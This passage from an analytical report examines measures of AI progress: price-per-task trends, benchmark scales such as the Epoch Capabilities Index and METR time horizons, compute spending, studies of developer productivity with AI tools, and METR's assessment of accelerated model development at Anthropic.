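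| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The periods differ because a version that compares prices over 13 months needs 13 months of data to measure its first change. That leaves only four monthly changes, which Zhu multiplied by three to get a yearly rate. With so little data, adding or removing a few months can reverse the sign, and all three intervals include both rises and falls.

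The token counts are also a problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to every earlier month, so the index would miss any change in how much a model wrote while it was on sale. The first version of the paper, in August 2026, reported that the price per task had stopped falling. Zhu withdrew that result in November and now considers only the fall in price per token established, and its size uncertain.

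Zhu cites a different estimate, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They counted reasoning tokens and took the cheapest combination of model and settings at each date. Zhu's task data cannot confirm or refute this trend because they include only 14 of the 87 models it is based on. There is no good evidence that tasks of a fixed difficulty have stopped getting cheaper.

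### Unsolved mathematics on a fixed budget

A benchmark can keep spending from inflating scores by giving every model the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced one that does this with 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

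Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. If it had spent its full budget on every problem, the run would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Most of that average comes from problems it failed to solve within the budget, since the two it solved cost at most $300 each.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. The increase from two to 17 can't be attributed to more spending, because the list counts every solution by anyone, with or without AI, and combines the official runs with Epoch AI's other attempts. Estimating the return on extra spending would require counting only the problems that the same model solved in additional attempts, and including the cost of all failed attempts.

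### How fast spending is growing

Ord's January 2025 essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train frontier models had grown about fourfold a year. Spending has grown at a similar rate since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Epoch AI put OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

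These totals overstate the cost of progress because they include the compute companies use to serve customers. OpenAI has argued that the growth pays for itself, since its compute and revenue have both roughly tripled each year. It says more compute produces better models, which bring in the money for more compute. Ord accepts the figures but suspects they mostly reflect revenue determining how much compute OpenAI can afford. He doubts that ten times the compute in a single year would have brought ten times the revenue.

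Rising demand may also make the best models more expensive to use. Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. It expects such a shortage to raise frontier model prices and push ordinary users towards smaller models, which would soon match today's best.

Fourfold growth cannot last long, because two more years of it would take Anthropic's compute bill to about $640 billion a year. The whole industry's capital spending on AI was only approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. In February 2026, Ord predicted that extra compute would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had before, with a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He did not rule out companies finding another way to turn compute into capability, as they had when pretraining stalled.

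## Does the choice of scale decide between linear and exponential?

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since September 2024, a trend Epoch AI describes as linear. METR's time horizon grew exponentially over 2024 and 2025, doubling about every three months. The two measures rank models in largely the same order, so most of the contrast comes from their units. The choice of scale matters less for prices, because an analyst looking for the cheapest model that matches GPT-3.5 only needs to know which models are at least as good, and the result is in dollars.

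### Scales with and without natural units

Dollars, hours and arithmetic operations have a true zero and a fixed unit, so it makes sense to say that one task costs twice as much as another or takes three times as long. Whether such a quantity grows linearly or exponentially is therefore a question of fact.

A benchmark percentage also has a zero, but it cannot pass 100%, so it cannot keep growing linearly or exponentially. It usually follows an S-curve, because a test contains questions of varying difficulty. A weak model fails almost all of them, and a small improvement barely changes its score. Once a model reaches the level of the typical question, a small improvement lets it answer many more. Near the top, only the hardest or faulty questions remain. Under the formula behind the index, a model that improved by the same amount each year could score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive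 years. Its yearly gain would rise from 15 percentage points to 23 and then shrink to 7, despite the constant underlying pace.

The curve is steeper when the questions are similar in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, 1,000 equally hard questions can detect small differences between models whose ability is close to that difficulty, but they reveal little about much weaker or stronger models. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini is three points higher on the index and scores 19%.

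The index undoes the S-curve by converting percentages into the logarithm of the odds of success, which makes it behave like a logarithm of difficulty. A different unit shows this. Replace each model's index value C with H = 2^(C/5), which doubles every five points, and do the same for each benchmark's difficulty. The formula then becomes

score = Hᵝ / (Hᵝ + H_bᵝ),

where H_b is the benchmark's difficulty in the new unit and β is a rescaled version of its slope. This formula ranks the models in the same order and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But a model series that gained 15 points a year on the old scale now improves eightfold a year. No benchmark result can favour one version over the other.

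Epoch AI calls the index linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay written with support from Forethought, disputes this, arguing that the size of each step comes from the assumed S-curve, which has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores determine only how the models rank, and any rescaling that preserves the ranking would work equally well. The essay also cites a test in which a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve.

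The steps don't always seem to match people's impressions. In the original version of the index, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues thought that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 might have made the later jump seem smaller, or that sparse data on older models might have distorted the estimate.

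### The two records since GPT-4

Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. OpenAI's first reasoning model in the series, o1-mini, reached 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 reached 142.7 that December. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and by November 2026 Epoch AI had scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a new record. Models without reasoning had gained only about 6 points a year.

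From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 points a year. Epoch AI says Fable 5.2 was above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. However, Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index, as Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method treats each capability as a range of plausible values, mainly to estimate uncertainty better. Small differences between older and newer values may therefore reflect the change in method.

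Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index also depends on how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. This kind of S-curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score taken literally would imply unlimited capability. Counting a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% would raise the capability implied by a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI by 11 points, though the combined estimate would rise less because it also uses other benchmarks.

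The next table gives 50% time horizons, with confidence intervals, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column gives the number of doublings since GPT-4.

| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | Interval | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 4.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 5.9 |
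| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 6.5 |

METR later revised its recent values down. The revised figures in the y-axis essay are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the full record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. All three are exponential, but in two years a one-hour horizon would grow to more than 200 hours at the fastest rate and to 13 hours at the slowest.

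### How far METR's tasks can measure

Time Horizon 1.1 uses 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task takes 30 hours. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and in spring 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is already close to that limit.

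Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure more capable models, but it can also change the trend. When METR moved from its first set of tasks to version 1.1, its time horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, partly because METR reassessed old models and partly because the two trends used somewhat different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

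The required success rate matters too. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on or slightly below it at 80%.

The human times also depend on which humans METR asks. According to the y-axis essay, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If everyone worked twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if experts had a larger advantage on long tasks than on short ones, timing only experts would make the horizon grow more slowly.

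The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rated how "messy" they were on a 16-point scale, counting features such as unclear goals. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the original long tasks averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do a messier 12-hour job.

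### Converting index points into hours

When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Naam uses the same rule of thumb. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times:

2^(15/5) = 8-fold a year.

A straight line on the index and an exponential in hours then describe the same progress.

The original paper gives a way to check the rule. Ho and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes to their unscaled capability score C as

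horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

They estimated that C had risen by 0.55 a year, which means the horizon grew 7.6-fold a year. Epoch AI later stretched the scale so that one original unit became about 24 index points. In the new units, the equation implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5-point rise, which is close to the rule.

The two models at either end of the scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5, give a less stable answer. GPT-5 is 24.2 points above GPT-4. Between them, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on METR's first set of tasks, or once every 5.2 points, and 5.9 times on version 1.1, or once every 4.1 points. At one doubling every 4.1 points, 15 points a year would mean the horizon grows 13-fold each year. The rule of thumb fits the tasks METR was using when Epoch AI proposed it, and any new set needs its own conversion.

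Predictions for new models are also uncertain. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, based on its score on Anthropic's version of the index. According to Naam, METR's estimate was three hours, one doubling lower. Naam's conversion gives GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of around 11 hours. An error of up to one doubling in either direction would put it between 5.5 and 22 hours.

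Whether hours or index points better represent capability is a separate question. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* shows what taking hours literally would imply. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, less than three months later, had one 426 minutes longer. That one update would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. With horizons measured at 80% success, it would still be worth about 40% of all earlier progress.

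The author suggests that the exponential growth in horizons comes partly from how people work. A slightly harder task can take a person many times longer, and studies of completion times find that differences in ability tend to multiply the time needed. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing only about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks. On this view, equal gains in ability produce exponentially longer horizons.

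This is a plausible account of ability, but task length in hours is still meaningful. It matters to a company deciding whether to give an agent an eight-hour task, so hours are the better unit for that decision. The company would still have to check that the agent succeeds often enough and costs less than a person. Neither scale can establish that one model is "twice as intelligent" as another.

### Whether progress has bent upwards

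If a straight line on the index means exponential growth in hours, an upward bend means that the growth rate has risen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a bend on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The main data began in 2023, but the index also included an earlier result for GPT-3.5.

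Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Two allowed a break, either at a date chosen from the data or between reasoning and other models. The other five curved upwards at different rates, including an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, so for that measure a straight line represented exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve represented much faster growth.

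A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early models only and compared its predictions with later results. It then repeated the test, adding one observation at a time. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or by filling in the days between releases, so that a burst of new models would not look like faster progress.

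Progress on the index, METR's horizon and the mathematics score sped up instead of following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. Several upward curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that exponential growth in hours switched to a faster rate, while a curve that kept bending upward would mean growth faster than any fixed exponential.

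WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not emphasised in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

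The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes that happened within a few months. Companies trained their models with more reinforcement learning, and the models used more compute on each answer. The test does not separate the effects of these changes.

Ho and colleagues had found a similar break using the original index. Their best estimate put it in April 2024, before o1 appeared, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they ran the same method on simulated data without any acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

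The y-axis essay offers another explanation for the bend. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as companies began training models for such tasks. By the index's estimates, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks also change in type as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single steps lasting seconds, and the trend steepened at about the point where models moved beyond them. The bend in both records could therefore be an artefact of a change in the type of task.

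The essay's author considers this far from proven, since newer tests may be sharper and the index may correct for that properly. The flat result on WeirdML does not settle the question, because both explanations predict no bend there. Still, the agreement between the index and the horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration than two independent measurements would be.

### Dividing progress by spending

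The units matter even more when an analyst divides capability by cost. Suppose a company quadruples its spending every year, roughly as Anthropic has done with compute. Its best model gains 15 index points a year, and the time horizon doubles with every five points. Spending and the horizon both start at 1.

| Year | Spending | Index | Horizon | Points gained per extra unit of spending | Horizon per unit of spending |
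|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 165 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 180 | 64 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 195 | 512 | 0.31 | 8 |

Three measures of the same company show different trends. Its return on each extra dollar, measured in index points, falls by three quarters every year, while its horizon per dollar doubles. The number of index points it gains each time spending doubles stays at 7.5.

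Dividing the index value by spending gives a meaningless result, because the ratio depends on the index's arbitrary zero point. The ratio falls from 150 to 41 in the first year, a drop of 73%. If Epoch AI had placed GPT-4 at zero instead of 125.8, the drop would be 60%.

With hours as the measure of output, the yearly change in output per dollar is

2^(g/p) / s,

where g is the yearly gain in index points, p is the number of points per doubling and s is the factor by which spending grows. When spending grows fourfold, the result is flat if the index gains 10 points a year and one doubling takes five points. At 14 points, the horizon per dollar rises by about 74% a year. At the 6 points a year of models without reasoning, it falls by 43%.

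Growth in the earlier period looks milder when measured by the time horizons themselves. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, cites research by Parker Whitfill and others that found both compute and time horizons growing 3- to 4-fold a year. If so, the horizon per unit of compute was roughly constant before the faster trend began.

This ratio relates a company's best model to its total spending, so it doesn't measure what a customer gets for a dollar. A longer horizon also means a model can finish longer tasks, not necessarily more of them.

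Holding the budget fixed removes the effect of rising spending. Ho and colleagues estimate that, with constant training compute, better methods alone would add about 0.3 original units a year, or roughly 7 index points. By their equation, that would triple the time horizon each year. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, which would multiply the time horizon by 1.4 to 6 each year. Progress on a fixed training budget would therefore be linear in index points and exponential in hours, though the rate is very uncertain.

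Output can also be measured in dollars of revenue. The y-axis essay's author considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about them directly. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If compute spending had grown fourfold a year throughout, revenue per dollar of compute would have fallen by a fifth in 2024, risen by 18% in 2025 and grown at an annual rate of twofold in early 2026. But revenue also rises when companies find more customers or raise prices. Todd also doubts that the fastest growth can last.

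### What would make the claim testable

Anyone who claims that growth is linear or exponential needs to measure output in natural units, such as completed tasks, with a fixed standard for what counts as completed. They also need to specify whose dollars they are counting, because a customer's bill excludes the cost of developing the model. They need a rival prediction as well, and a period long enough to distinguish it from their own.

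For example, an analyst could choose a set of eight-hour software tasks, keep them private so that developers cannot train on them, and record the lowest price per completed task each year. Suppose that price is $100 now and $50 a year later, so that tasks per dollar have doubled. If tasks per dollar keep growing by the same amount each year, the price will be $33 after two years and $20 after four. If they keep doubling each year, it will be $25 and $6.25. The two forecasts are fairly close after two years, but after four the linear forecast is more than three times the exponential one.

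## How much faster do people work with AI tools?

Uplift is how many times more productive a person is with AI than without it. For software developers, estimates range from a slowdown, found in a trial in early 2025, to a quadrupling of output, which Anthropic's researchers estimated for themselves in March 2026. Models improved a great deal in between, but the methods also differ, since the first result comes from an experiment and the second from asking people.

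### METR's randomised trial

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because AI use is assigned at random. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran one for METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

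Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. The developers worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

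The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. But the trial was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting.

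The 19% figure is for tools that are now several generations old. But the developers' beliefs differed from the trial's measurements by about 40 percentage points, which is still relevant because much of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial cleanly

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, which makes them about 1.2 times faster. The confidence interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. AI cut the time per task by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

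METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial probably understates the benefit because it missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

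Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign AI to some developers and not others, but those who refuse to give up AI would then be even harder to recruit.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or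 2.09 times as many.

Nobody assigned AI use at random, so some of that rise could have other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To account for company-wide trends, they used coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by roughly 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with further use.

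The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI estimate the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the view of He and colleagues, these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But productive developers may use AI more, which would inflate the main estimate.

The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company merged a slightly smaller share of pull requests, down from 91% to 85%, and developers did not undo a larger share of changes.

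These rates are weaker evidence of quality than they would have been before, because people checked less of the code. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Code can also have faults or be hard to maintain even if no one undoes it within a few months.

AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain METR's first result, because the developers in that study worked on large, mature projects.

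Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which raised the AI cost per pull request more than tenfold, to about $19. The company set no limit on AI use and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. AI laboratories may be more like this company than a typical one.

### Why more code leads to fewer extra products

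A pull request is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output from lines of code to finished software for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. This reduces but does not eliminate the risk of mistaking a busy period for an effect of AI.

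Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and then adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows the combined effect at each stage.

| Stage | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
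| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The figure for releases includes no effect from agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that each stage adds. Someone has to review the code, fit it together with other changes, test the product and decide when it is ready. In their model, if output at one stage rises by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by

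[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's work. If θ is 0.5 and one stage produces 2.8 times as much, the next stage produces only 1.24 times as much. Even unlimited output from the first stage would raise that to only 1.26 times. If σ were 1, the same increase in the first stage would raise the next stage's output to 1.67 times its original level.

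Demirer and colleagues also looked at four online marketplaces for software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

The 1.3-fold gain in releases does not apply directly to AI labs, because much of their code is for internal use and their final product is a better model. But labs also need people to review work and decide what to use.

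### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code per engineer rose eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, but this comparison has no control group, and Anthropic does not treat the rise as an eightfold gain in productivity. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research the extra code represents.

He assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI does not help with anything else. He then used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which

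research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8-fold.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a certain degree, so Kwa also tried other assumptions. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding and more time on the other work. AI must then have made coding far more than eight times faster for them to produce eight times as much code in less time. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would explain the increase.

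| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because of a mathematical coincidence. A small change in σ near 1 has no first-order effect on uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², which is about 7.4 and so close to eight.

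The result depends more on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code that adds little, because it is easy or fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagree.

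The GitHub results give reason to doubt even that. Lines of code there rose 17-fold. By Kwa's basic formula, that would mean a fourfold gain in output, but developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases. Anthropic's engineers may use AI better than these developers do, and each release may contain more than before, but the number of lines still seems a poor guide to the value of the work.

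### What people say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains. Unlike counts of code, a poll can capture help with planning and analysis, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI.

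METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately because AI can save a lot of time on a task that isn't worth much. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days, even though the project hardly needs one.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. On one of these questions, respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times in March 2027.

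Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may overrepresent AI enthusiasts. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Only two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

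METR (2026) separately estimated how much time AI saved its technical staff, using records of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. It estimated that AI made seven people about 1.5 to 13 times faster at the tasks they used it for. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain because they cover only work done with the agent.

### Why one person's uplift is not the laboratory's

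Suppose coding takes up 40% of an engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so the engineer is

1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56 times faster.

If AI also made the other 60% of the work 1.3 times faster, the total would reach 2.0.

This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose the engineer still spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on code but now produces ten times as much. Without AI, that code would have taken 160 hours and the other work 24, or 184 hours in total. By that measure the engineer is 4.6 times faster, even though the tool is the same.

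The gain in value is between 1.56 and 4.6 times. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe a general ordering in which the gain is smallest on old tasks and largest on new ones. The engineer's extra code has value, but usually less per line than the code that was worth writing before AI. If value follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.4 on coding, the engineer's work is worth 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as much.

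Some of the new tasks have very large estimated time savings. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened. The fixes greatly reduced one class of errors, but they don't amount to four extra years of the company's most important engineering.

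The overall gain also depends on how much of the work AI affects. In an example from METR (2026), AI makes some tasks five times faster, but total output rises by only about 17% because those tasks have a weight of 11% in the calculation.

A laboratory gains even less, because its staff depend on one another and share limited computing power for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that in April 2026, AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as if they had worked 1.6 times as fast, but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the work behind better methods, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. These are one person's best guesses, made before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

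Kwa's figures are higher. He uses a rule suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt: if computing power stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, if researchers became 2.8 times as productive, the laboratory's research would go about 1.8 times as fast. To double its pace, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

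## Has progress at the laboratories sped up, and did AI cause it?

Researchers can work faster without their laboratory making faster progress, so the rate at which the laboratory's models improve is a better measure. Outsiders usually see only the models a company releases, but METR got a closer look at Anthropic in 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The evidence for the speed-up is better than the evidence for its cause, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for both.

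### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the compute used in different parts of training, and data on headcount, code, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. According to the extracts that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR also saw how efficient Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning methods had been over time. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's own measurements.

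METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose only that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that even researchers who saw the hidden evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

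METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two further disclosures. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

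METR does not seem to have hoped for or expected this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR says a marked speed-up would be surprising because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on compute, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast.

### Why the estimate is 1.9, and why it could be 1.1 or 2.9

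METR's main measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers Anthropic's unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

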